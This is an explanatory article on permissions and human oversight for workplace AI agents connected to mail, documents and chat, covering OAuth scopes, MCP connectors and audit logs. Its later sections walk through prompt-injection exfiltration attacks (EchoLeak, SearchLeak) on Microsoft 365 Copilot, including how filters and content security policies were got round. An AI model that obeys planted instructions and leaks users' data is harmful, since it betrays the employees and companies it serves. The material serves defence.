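# Human oversight and permissions for AI agents that work with company mail, documents and chat

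## What is a workplace agent, and why does its access need limits?

A workplace agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read or change a company's mail, documents, calendar or chat. A chatbot without such tools only produces text for the person who asked, while a workplace agent can also search a mailbox, open a file, or post or delete a message on an employee's behalf, often with the employee's own access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a pattern in which a user states a task in ordinary language and a model completes it by calling tools in a loop. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file.

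Many employees have already granted this kind of access. Apprize360 surveyed 492 knowledge workers in seven countries in March 2026 for Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reported that 37.6% of them had given an AI tool access to their email inbox and 38.4% to files or cloud storage. All of them had used AI in the previous three months, so the share among all office workers is probably lower. Companies seem to be further along in running agents than in connecting them. In the Harris Poll survey of 1,640 IT decision-makers for Box's *Agentic AI is here* (2026), conducted in April and May 2026, 83% said their organisations ran agents and 36% said they had connected agents to trusted company content across many use cases. Okta sells identity software and Box sells document storage, so both have an interest in the subject. Box's figures are also unweighted, so they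 describe only the people who answered.

### One run of the morning digest agent

A simple example is the morning digest agent, which summarises an employee's unread mail each morning and posts the summary to one team chat channel.

At half past seven a timer starts the program that runs the agent. The program sends the model the employee's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, a request to a program that consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In this case the tool is "search mail" and the arguments specify unread messages since yesterday morning. The model can't access the mailbox directly, so the program passes the request to a connector, the software that links an agent to a service such as Outlook, Google Drive or Slack. The connector sends the request to the mail service with a credential showing that the agent may read this mailbox.

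The mail service returns the messages, and the program adds their text to the model's context, the text from which it generates its next words. The context now holds the employee's instructions, a note from a manager, a customer's complaint, two newsletters and a message from a stranger. The model writes a summary, then issues another tool call, "post message", with the channel name and the summary as its arguments. The chat connector posts the summary, and everyone in the channel can read it.

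Even when nothing goes wrong, an agent that searches an employee's mail and posts what it finds in a chat channel shows the channel's members information from mail that nobody sent to them. That can include a question about someone's salary. Outsiders can also put text in front of the model, because anyone who knows the employee's address can send mail that the agent may read. However, both the search and the post pass through ordinary software before they take effect, and that software can block either one.

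### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to outside services. Two engineers at the AI company Anthropic designed it, and the company released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) explains that without a shared protocol, developers have to write M × N integrations to connect M applications to N services. With MCP, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of M + N. For ten applications and fifty services, that is 60 pieces of software instead of 500. Anthropic calls these servers "connectors" in its own products, and an employee can add one in a few seconds.

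The Model Context Protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits in their release post for the 28 July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An unknown share of these downloads comes from automated builds, so the figure shows heavy use by developers but is a poor guide to how many companies have connected their mail.

The Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), sets out the exchange. The client requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and schema, a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the name and arguments to the server, receives the result and gives it to the model. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself, based on its context and the user's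 request. No code fixes the digest agent's order of "search, summarise, post", so the model produces that order anew each morning from the text in its context, some of which comes from outsiders.

### Why a model can take a message for an instruction

Older software has a similar problem called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately so that the database cannot treat the input as a command.

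Language models have no equivalent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Nothing in that process marks one part as an instruction and another as material to work on. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content the agent reads, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system that scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling it to approve the application. A line in the stranger's email could direct the digest agent in the same way.

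The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people usually assumed that the user would type the hostile text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker doesn't use the system directly but plants text where the model will later retrieve it. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and their own test applications. They also anticipated the risk in office work, mentioning assistants that read mail, draw on personal data and send messages accordingly, and warned that an attacker could make a model give a false summary of someone else's email.

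Developers label each part of a context as coming from the system's operator, the user or a tool. They train the model to give the operator's text the most authority, then the user's, then the tool's. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels, delimiters and written warnings as good engineering practice, but not as "a hard security boundary".

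In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation for the weakness. They put different role labels on identical passages of web text and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then tested text that sounded like a user but was labeled as tool output. In three models, the classifier gave a probability of 79% to 88% that this was user text. The models were identifying the speaker largely by how the text sounded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

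An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in content, because some of those instructions are part of the job. If a colleague writes "please tell the team that the office is closed on Friday", a good digest includes it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue and summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor information about where an instruction came from, since everything arrives in one context.

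The same researchers point out that this is a problem for security engineering, which normally relies on components that behave the same way every time. Even if a model refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can keep searching for the remaining 1%. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should try to reduce both its likelihood and the damage it can do.

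### The confused deputy

The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do, and computer scientists had a name for this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in a file in the system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's permission let it overwrite that file even though the user had no right to, and the billing records were lost.

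According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the user who ran it and another from the operators, and had no way to show which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority for their own ends. Hardy also observes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the permission. Similarly, an agent that summarizes mail only for the mailbox's owner is fairly harmless, but once someone lets it post or send messages, the mailbox's contents can leak through it.

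His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and nobody can give a token for a file they have no right to use. This works because a compiler with separate tokens uses each for its proper purpose. A language model may not do this reliably, since it can mistake a stranger's request for its user's. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable". He repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The morning digest agent's design breaks this rule, because the agent posts to the team channel right after reading mail from a stranger who cannot post there.

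### Least privilege

The oldest general answer is to give every program only the privilege it needs to do its job, a principle that Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. A program with few permissions can do only limited damage, whether the cause is an attack, a bug or a mistake, so the limits help even when nobody has predicted what will go wrong. When someone misuses a permission, investigators also have fewer programs to examine.

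A conventional app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can work out the necessary permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a general-purpose agent has no fixed set of tasks. For example, "Comment on issue 745" requires permission to write in one comment box, while "Summarise issue 745" requires no write permission. The second request may follow the first within a minute, when the agent's context already contains text from outsiders.

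The digest agent is an easier case because its task is the same every day. It has to read one person's unread mail and post to one channel. It doesn't need to send or delete mail, open documents, post anywhere else, or have any access for the rest of the day. The mail and chat services determine how closely an administrator can match the agent's permissions to those needs. Even a perfect match would leave a risk, because the agent could post a harmful digest using the same permissions it needs to post a good one.

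### Three sources of harm

An outside attacker has no account at the company and relies on the agent to read a planted message and act on it. Useful defences keep planted content away from powerful tools and close the routes through which data could leave, including those that do not look like sending.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. It might misread a thread and report a rejected offer as accepted, or archive messages to tidy the inbox when nobody asked it to. The second error is overreach, an action beyond the task the agent was given. A filter for malicious text won't catch either error. Narrow permissions, reversible actions and a check before irreversible ones are more useful here.

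Finally, an insider can use the agent to reach data they should not see. Suppose the digest agent belongs to a manager and takes questions from members of the channel. One of them might ask what the manager's mail says about redundancies, and if the agent answers with the manager's access, that person will find out. The same thing can happen without ill intent when an agent's search turns up a file that has been shared too widely for years. THE Journal's *Content Infrastructure, Governance Lag Behind Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 49% of organisations in Box's survey had seen an AI tool surface content that the user should not have been able to access. The rate was 60% among organisations that called themselves leading-edge and 46% among early-stage ones. Box attributes the difference to leaders running more agents and noticing more incidents, which is plausible, as 28% of the early-stage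 group either knew of no incident or had never looked for one. The remedy is to check each request against the access rights of the person making it and to correct the sharing settings on the files themselves.

### The human in the loop

Companies often add a further safeguard meant to cover all of these cases, a "human in the loop" who can stop an agent's action before it takes effect, usually by refusing an approval request. Model Context Protocol states that there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny tool calls, and that applications should show users a call's arguments before sending it, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement, so a product can follow the protocol without ever asking anyone for approval.

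The person who approves an agent's actions is expected to catch what the model missed, such as an unfamiliar recipient, the wrong channel or a deletion that nobody requested. Experiments are needed to show whether people do catch these problems. An employee who approves each of the digest agent's posts sees the summary and the channel name. She can spot a salary figure that should not be there, but she can't tell whether the summary misstates a customer's email unless she reads the email herself, which is the work she wanted the agent to do. If the harm comes from an insider, the person approving the request may be the one who wanted the data.

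## How do organisations give an agent access to mail, documents and chat?

Before the morning digest agent can read a mailbox or post to a channel, someone has to give it a credential that the mail and chat services accept. Programs used to ask for the user's password, which gave them access to the whole account until the user changed it. Microsoft, Google and Slack now use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user or administrator give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

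### An OAuth grant from consent to revocation

Suppose the employee's mail is in Outlook and she clicks "Connect" in the digest agent's settings. Her browser opens a Microsoft sign-in page and sends Microsoft a request that identifies the agent's program and lists scopes, which are named permissions. For example, Mail.Read lets a program read messages, and Mail.Send lets it send them. After signing in, she sees a consent screen with the program's name and a short description of each scope.

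If she accepts, the sign-in service gives the program a one-time code, which the program exchanges for two tokens. The access token is a signed string that records the user, the program and the scopes. In Microsoft's system it typically expires within 60 to 90 minutes, according to Anthropic's security guide for its Microsoft 365 connector. The refresh token lasts much longer, but the program can use it only to get new access tokens.

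When the agent searches an employee's mail, the connector attaches an access token to the request. The mail service checks the token's signature, expiry and scopes, then applies the employee's access rights. If the token includes only the Mail.Read scope, a request to send mail fails regardless of the model's output. This is called deterministic enforcement, because ordinary code makes the check without relying on the model's judgement.

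By the next morning the access token has expired, so the connector uses the refresh token to get a new one without the user's involvement. Microsoft's refresh tokens expire by default after 90 days of inactivity. A digest that runs every working day never reaches that limit, so the original grant of access can last for years.

The employee can disconnect the agent, or an administrator can withdraw the consent given to it. Either step stops the agent from renewing its access, but an access token it already holds may work until it expires, because many services check tokens without contacting the sign-in service each time. Anthropic describes permission changes in Microsoft's admin centre as immediate, but an administrator dealing with an attack would be wise to switch off the connector as well.

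Scopes specify the kinds of data and action an agent is allowed, but not the purpose. For example, Mail.Read covers every message in the mailbox at any hour, and Microsoft offers no scope for "unread mail, once a day, to write a summary". The mail service also can't distinguish a valid request prompted by the employee's instructions from one prompted by a line in a stranger's email.

### Delegated access, application access and agent identity

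Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365, its system for managing agents, describes three ways an agent can have access. The agent can act on behalf of a user, as an application, or with its own user identity.

With delegated access, the agent acts as a signed-in user. Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a post for the security company Red Canary, explains that the agent can do only what both its own permissions and the user's permissions allow. For example, the scope Files.Read.All lets the agent open only the files that the user can open, not every file in the company. The user does not have to be present. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes refresh tokens as suitable for background processes, so an agent can use them to prepare a digest before the user wakes up.

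With application access, the program signs in with its own credential, so no user's rights limit what it can reach. Microsoft requires an administrator to grant these permissions. Mail.Read is much broader as an application permission than as a delegated one, because it covers every mailbox in the company unless an administrator restricts it. An IT department might choose this model to run one digest service for two hundred employees. If a planted message took control of that service, the attacker could reach all two hundred mailboxes, whereas a hijacked delegated agent could reach only one employee's mail.

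With an agent identity, the agent has an account that people can message and share files with, much as they would with a new colleague. Microsoft uses "agent identity" slightly differently, for the directory entry of any registered agent, including one that acts for a user, and calls the optional second account an "agent's user account". The underlying service, Entra Agent ID, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. The service blocks agents from receiving some of the most powerful permissions, such as the right to change any application in the directory.

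| | Delegated access | Application access | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose permissions apply | The overlap of the program's scopes and the user's rights | The program's own, often company-wide | Whatever people have shared with the agent's account |
| How long access lasts | Short tokens, renewed until they lapse or someone revokes the grant | Until an administrator removes the permission or the credential expires | Persistent, and it grows with each file or message shared |
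| What the log records | The user, and the program or agent in a separate field | The program, with no user | The agent's account |
| Who can revoke it | The user or an administrator | An administrator | An administrator, or file by file the people who shared them |

An agent with its own identity starts with no access, whereas one with delegated access inherits the files an employee may have accumulated over ten years. But Microsoft warns that an agent with its own identity may have content that some participants in a conversation cannot open, and that anyone who can interact with it "might receive responses based on the agent's full access" unless guardrails prevent this. For example, if a manager forwards a salary review to a digest agent with its own account, the agent may use it weeks later to answer a colleague's question. No one has violated any permissions, because the manager shared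 the file and the colleague is allowed to talk to the agent.

Microsoft limits access partly by filtering what the model sees. Its own Sales Development Agent, for example, removes unrelated deals from the context before replying to a customer. For agents from other companies, Microsoft supplies identities, policies and label information but does not control what the agents do while running. An administrator can block an agent that lacks the required controls. Microsoft advises employees to begin with material that is not sensitive, which is sensible but does not protect sensitive material once the agent moves on to real work.

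Each agent can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it. Microsoft builds all agents of one kind from a shared template called a blueprint, so if a fault appears in a company's sales assistants, an administrator can disable them all or revoke a permission from them all in one operation.

### A worked example: Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector

Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector links its Claude model to Outlook, OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, using only delegated access. According to Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector*, company plans require two approvals before any employee can connect. First, an owner of the company's Claude account switches the connector on. Then a Global Administrator of the company's Microsoft tenant (its separate area of Microsoft's cloud) consents to the scopes once for everyone.

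Employees then sign in with their work accounts and do not see a consent screen. This spares them a long technical list, but the people whose mail the agent will read never see what the company has agreed to.

Signing in starts a two-stage exchange called the on-behalf-of flow. The employee's sign-in produces an access token that works only with Anthropic's MCP server for Microsoft 365. When Claude calls a tool, the server sends Microsoft this token and its own credential. Microsoft returns a second token for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach mail, files and chat. Only the server can use the second token, and the employee and the Claude app never hold it, so someone who steals a token from the employee's browser does not gain direct access to her mail.

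Anthropic lists 38 permissions, including permission to read mail, calendars, chats, channel messages, meeting transcripts and recordings, and every SharePoint site the user can open. Apart from sign-in, the digest agent needs permission only to read mail, post to a channel and perhaps look up the channel's name. Mail.Read.Shared, which is easy to overlook, also lets the agent search shared mailboxes, such as a complaints or recruitment inbox that the employee helps to run.

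#### Can the connector only read?

Anthropic's pages give different impressions of whether its Microsoft 365 connector is read-only, partly because the connector has changed and partly because "read-only" can describe either the permissions or the product's settings. The original announcement, *Claude and your productivity platforms*, presented a tool for searching and analysing. Office365ITPros, an independent Microsoft 365 blog, tried the connector in April 2026 for *Using the Microsoft 365 Connector for Claude* and found that Claude could not create documents, messages or mail.

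According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), that changed on 7 July 2026, when the company added tools to draft and send mail, manage calendars, and create and update files, but left Teams read-only. It added tools for sending Teams messages in September, according to its *Connect to Microsoft 365*.

As of early December 2026, the consent request includes write scopes such as Mail.Send, Files.ReadWrite.All and ChannelMessage.Send. An administrator who accepts it approves all of them for the whole tenant. A tenant that consented before Anthropic added these scopes stays read-only until an administrator approves the new list. For the ordinary Claude apps, the company must also enable the write tools in Claude's settings. Claude is therefore read-only by default in a newly connected company, even though the company has already approved write permissions.

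Anthropic also plans to change these settings on or after 9 December for companies that added the connector before 9 November 2026. It would turn on any write tool that is still blocked by default and require the user's approval for each use. An administrator who wants a tool to stay off has to set it to "Blocked". The change should make no practical difference to a company whose tenant never approved the write scopes, because Microsoft would refuse the calls.

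#### What revoking a permission does

An administrator can revoke scopes one at a time in Microsoft's admin centre, after which the matching tools return an error. According to Anthropic's security guide, revoking Sites.Read.All blocks SharePoint, revoking Chat.Read blocks Teams chat, and revoking Files.Read or Files.Read.All blocks reading from OneDrive. To stop Claude from sending Teams messages, the administrator has to revoke ChatMessage.Send, ChannelMessage.Send and Chat.Create.

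The guide also says revoking Mail.Read blocks Outlook. That was probably enough when the connector could only read. But in its instructions for companies that run Claude Desktop through another provider, Anthropic treats Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Read.Shared as alternative permissions for reading mail. An administrator who wants to block access to mail should revoke all three and then test the result.

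According to those instructions, requesting fewer scopes in the app's configuration does not reduce the permissions in its tokens, because Microsoft includes every scope the company has approved for that app until someone removes the approval. The instructions also warn that an administrator who repeats consent must approve all of the app's permissions or none. For example, if a Teams tool fails because the company's old consent lacks a newly added read permission, the standard fix is to consent again, which restores, without notice, every write permission the administrator had removed.

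Disconnecting one employee is simpler. She can do it herself and reconnect later without asking anyone, as long as the company's consent is still in place. After a suspected attack, an administrator may also want to remove her from the list of permitted users.

### Google Workspace and Slack

Setting up Anthropic's Microsoft connector starts with an administrator's consent, whereas Google has companies control access app by app. In Google's admin console, a company marks each outside app as trusted, limited or blocked, and each Google service as restricted or unrestricted. Employees can consent to an app themselves if it asks only for unrestricted services. They cannot add an app that asks for a restricted service unless the company trusts the app.

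For Gmail and Drive, a company can also choose to restrict only a list of high-risk scopes. The Gmail list includes sending mail, reading messages and even reading only their metadata, such as senders and dates. A digest agent would therefore need a high-risk scope just to read mail, and the company would have to mark it as trusted, a status that covers all Workspace services. The employee still has to consent to each scope, but if the company trusted an app for reading mail, the vendor could later ask the employee for permission to send it too, and no administrator would need to agree.

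When an administrator restricts a Google service, untrusted apps that were using it quickly stop working, and Google revokes their tokens.

Google opened its own MCP server for Workspace to developers as a public preview on 1 May 2026, according to Google's *New* (2026). The server lets agents search mail and write drafts, manage calendars, and read and reply to chat messages. Its Drive tools can manage permissions, so an agent with access to them could change who can open a file. Google also introduced usage tiers, citing the risk of "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning that an agent might move a large amount of data out of Workspace at once. Volume limits help with that risk but would not stop an agent from including a single confidential sentence in a digest.

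Slack's usual arrangement is closer to an agent identity. When a workspace installs an app, the app normally receives a bot account and a token for it. One scope lets the bot read the history of public channels it has joined, and another lets it post. The bot can join a private channel only if a member adds it. Colleagues can see the bot in the member list, and its messages appear under its own name, marked as written by an app. Slack also offers user tokens, which work like delegated access and let an app search or post as a particular person.

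A bot token belongs to the installation, not to the employee who set it up, so it can remain valid after she leaves the company. It does not expire unless the developer has chosen tokens that rotate. Workspace owners can require approval before anyone installs an app, and they can remove one later. For the digest agent, a bot account that belongs to a single channel suits the posting half of the job. The reading half still needs access to the employee's mailbox, so the agent often ends up with two credentials under two different access models. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, its own agent inside Slack. Employees on company plans give Claude a task by mentioning it in a conversation.

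### Agents that employees connect themselves

Some employees use AI without waiting for the IT department. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* cites a report by the security company Netskope, which found that almost a third of workers used AI covertly at work. Connecting an agent exposes more than pasting text into a chatbot, because the agent has continuing access, including to messages that other people write later.

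Whether employees can give an agent access themselves depends on settings that many companies have never examined. Google lets employees authorise outside apps unless the company restricts the service or blocks unknown apps. Companies that use Microsoft may let employees consent to some permissions, but others, such as reading all channel messages, always need an administrator's approval.

By approving Anthropic's connector for the company's own Claude account, an administrator could unintentionally let employees link their work mailboxes to personal Claude accounts. This is possible because Anthropic also offers the connector on free and personal plans, and Microsoft records consent for the whole tenant. The company's settings for write tools and its records of conversations would not cover those personal accounts. Anthropic provides a setting that confines work accounts to the company's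 own Claude organisation, but the administrator has to turn it on.

Companies can find many of these connections after they are made. Google's console lists each app that has accessed company data, with its number of users and its scopes, usually within 24 to 48 hours of authorisation. Microsoft's audit log records an event whenever someone grants a delegated permission. Neither record shows when an employee forwards mail to an outside address or uploads files by hand, because these actions don't involve an OAuth grant.

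### Why delegated access inherits every sharing mistake

On 1 December 2026 a technology consultant posted a comic video in which an employee asks Microsoft's assistant Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and advises her to plan around losing her job in February. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, asked security researchers how realistic this was. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for agents, said he had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it.

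In such cases the permission system works as designed, because Copilot shows only what the user already has permission to view. But employees can view far more than anyone intended, through sites shared with the whole company, links that anyone can open, and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years.

These mistakes used to do less harm because few people knew the files existed. ad-cloud-sec's *Privileged Accounts and the Claude M365 Connector*, a post on a security blog, argues that the effort of finding a file was a safeguard and that conversational search removes it. Anthropic's connector searches every SharePoint site the user can open, and administrators cannot limit it to selected sites. An employee might ask about budgets and get an answer from a finance folder she last needed three jobs ago. Easier search is a plausible explanation for much of the unwanted exposure that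 organisations reported in Box's survey.

The blog also argues that SharePoint and Global Administrator accounts can search files across the entire company through the connector, because delegated access takes on their administrative rights. This does not extend to mail, because those roles do not give access to other people's mailboxes. When the blogger reported the file access in April 2026, Anthropic replied, in the blogger's paraphrase, that such accounts already have that access and that the connector merely reflects it. The claim about files is worth testing in each company, because Microsoft has traditionally required these administrators to add themselves to a site before reading it. Keeping administrative accounts off the connector takes little effort, whether or not the claim is true.

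Companies do best to correct these sharing settings before they deploy the agent. Microsoft announced tools for this on 17 November 2026, including an assistant that lists a company's overshared sites in order of priority when an administrator asks. Someone still has to decide who should have access to each site, which may take months in a large company.

### Sensitivity labels and data-loss rules

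Companies try to keep sensitive material away from agents even when the user can open it. They attach sensitivity labels, such as "Confidential", to files and messages, but a label only describes the item. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, points out that a company can have a library full of files labelled "Highly Confidential" without any rule that makes Copilot act on the label. To enforce a label, the company needs either encryption with limited usage rights or a data-loss prevention rule, which blocks certain uses of content that meets a condition.

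Office365ITPros tested such a rule with a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelled confidential. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content, which still confirmed that the project existed.

The same kind of rule failed in early 2026. Customers reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was summarising mail with confidential labels, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft acknowledged the fault in an advisory dated 3 February and attributed it to a code error that affected messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

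Microsoft told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. That is fair, since the messages were the user's own. But the companies had set up the rule to keep such material out of Copilot's answers even for authorised readers, and for at least two weeks it did not work in one of the most obvious places to test. A digest agent that reads only incoming mail would not have touched those folders, but an agent that reports each evening on what its user has sent would have summarised the confidential messages too.

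Labels also don't protect a sensitive file that nobody labelled. Microsoft plans a control that would keep such files out of answers from Cowork, one of its Copilot agents, if an automatic scan has already classified them as sensitive. WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date. An agent's output needs protection too. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates take on the highest label found among their sources, as Kusenberg (2026) demonstrated with a fictional acquisition in *Copilot Created the Document*. But the morning digest is a chat message, not a file, so a company can't assume that a label will follow the text into the channel.

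A rule that names Copilot may also have no effect on another company's agent. Some protections still apply because they work at a lower level. Office365ITPros found that Claude could not open encrypted files when it failed to obtain a licence to use them. When Office365ITPros excluded a site from Copilot through a setting called restricted content discovery, the site also disappeared from Claude's results, because both products rely on SharePoint's search. Anthropic has added a label check, but only to the version of its connector that runs on the employee's computer. That version blocks items with any of up to 48 labels that the administrator lists, as well as any item whose label it cannot read. Blocking unreadable labels will annoy some users, but it is safer because a failure then hides a file instead of exposing it.

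### What a log can show about who decided

If an audit log names only the employee, investigators cannot tell from an entry whether she or the agent acted, or why. Suppose the log records that she posted a message containing a customer's bank details to the team channel. She may have typed it herself or told the agent to include the details. The agent may also have included them because it misread something, or because a stranger's email instructed it to.

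Microsoft has begun to separate these cases. When a registered agent acts for someone, its token names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. Microsoft's directory logs also include a field showing whether an event involved an agent, an agent's user account or neither.

Such records still take work to interpret. Graeber staged a case in which an agent sent an email titled "Here is your invoice" to an outside finance chief on his behalf. The mail log gave his name, the agent's identification number and a Microsoft internet address. He had to match that entry with a second log to find the address the request really came from, and with a third to learn the agent's name and scopes. He still had to infer from a combination of fields that the agent had acted for a person, because no single field records this directly. The mail log also shows that the agent's request did not save a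 copy to his Sent Items, so he could not have found the email there.

Colleagues have less evidence than investigators of whether an agent or an employee acted. Emails that Claude sends through Anthropic's connector contain a header identifying them as agent-initiated, but Teams messages, calendar changes and file changes have no such tag. A digest that Claude posts in Teams appears under the employee's name, and readers may reasonably assume that she wrote it or at least checked it.

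A log entry that names the agent rules out only that the employee typed the message by hand. To tell whether the message came from her request, the agent's error or a stranger's instruction, an investigator needs the text in the model's context at the time of the tool call and a record of anyone who approved the call. Microsoft's log holds the time, user, operation and item. Anthropic logs tool use and keeps the results when they are part of a stored chat. The evidence about who decided is therefore split between the two companies' records. If the employee connected the agent through a personal account, her employer may have no right to see Anthropic's records, which matter most here.

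## How can an agent that only reads and summarises leak data or mislead its user?

Suppose the employee removes the digest agent's permission to post. Its only remaining permission is to read her mail, and it shows the summary of her unread messages only to her, in a chat window in her browser. A stranger's email could still cause her mail to leak outside the company, because displaying the summary can involve requests to other computers. The email could also make the summary false, which requires no outside connection.

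### How data leaves without a send permission

The simplest way for such an agent to leak data is through an image in its answer. The answer usually includes the image only as a web address, which the user's browser requests automatically. The address can contain extra text, which the server normally logs. If the model writes a login code into the address of an image on an attacker's server, the attacker can read the code in the log, even if the image doesn't exist.

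A leak of this kind usually has five stages:

1. An outsider sends a message, and the company's mail service stores it.
2. The employee makes a routine request, and the agent retrieves the message along with her own material.
3. The model follows the instructions in the message.
4. The model puts private data into something that a program will fetch automatically, such as an image address.
5. The program fetches it, and the data reaches the attacker's server.

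The mail service checks the agent's scopes when the agent searches the mailbox, and that search is legitimate. The service makes no check when the data leaves, because it receives no request to send anything.

Besides images, data can leak through links that the user clicks and tools that write to public places, such as a public code repository (Microsoft, 2025). An attacker who can observe whether the agent used a certain tool can learn one bit of information from that alone. An agent that can open web pages can also leak data, since requesting a page discloses the page's address to whoever runs the site.

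By June 2025, according to Willison (2025), such leaks had appeared in "a dozen different products". Researchers have documented them in most detail in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### EchoLeak: an email and an ordinary question

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). It published its findings on 11 June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address.

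Microsoft uses classifiers, models trained to recognise prompt injection, to keep hostile text away from Copilot. Researchers got past them with an email whose instructions were written as if for the human recipient and didn't mention an AI. A classifier strict enough to catch such an email would probably also block many ordinary requests from colleagues.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email. For each question, it looks for passages related to what the user asked rather than reading the whole mailbox. The researchers therefore wrote a long email covering many subjects that employees ask about, such as leave and staff induction. An attacker would not need this step against the digest agent, which reads every unread message.

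Once the email was in its context, Copilot followed the instruction to choose the most sensitive information in that context and write it into an image address. That information could come from the conversation or from any file or message Copilot had fetched. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company makes the model use internal company data without the user's consent.

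Two ordinary software checks should still have stopped the data. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter did not recognise one link format. Copilot's web page also had a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were. The researchers found one in Teams that would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server.

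The researchers could also make Copilot leave the hostile email out of the sources it cited, so the employee would have little reason to suspect anything. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link, although here she did have to ask Copilot a question.

Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have used to prevent the attack. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports, and told the researchers that the attack had affected no customers.

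### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

A year later, on 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack that did not need a stored message. The attacker sent the victim a link to Copilot's own search page. The link contained a search query, which Copilot followed as an instruction as soon as the page opened. The victim had to click once, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, and tools that block suspicious links tend to let such addresses through.

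In the demonstration, Copilot found an email and put its subject line into an image address. A subject line alone can be valuable because some services include one-time login codes in it. Varonis says the same method could reach email text, calendar entries and files.

Copilot had a filter that turned images in its answers into harmless text, but the filter ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the filter removed it. The content security policy still limited where images could come from, but it allowed Microsoft's Bing. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, so its servers passed the email title to the attacker.

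Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower scores on the standard ten-point severity scale, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ only because of the entry for user interaction, which is listed as required in the 6.5 record in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and as none in the 7.5 record in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026). Microsoft's 6.5 fits the attack better, since the victim has to click.

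Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published its account. STAR Labs gives Microsoft's exploitation status for it as "Not Exploited".

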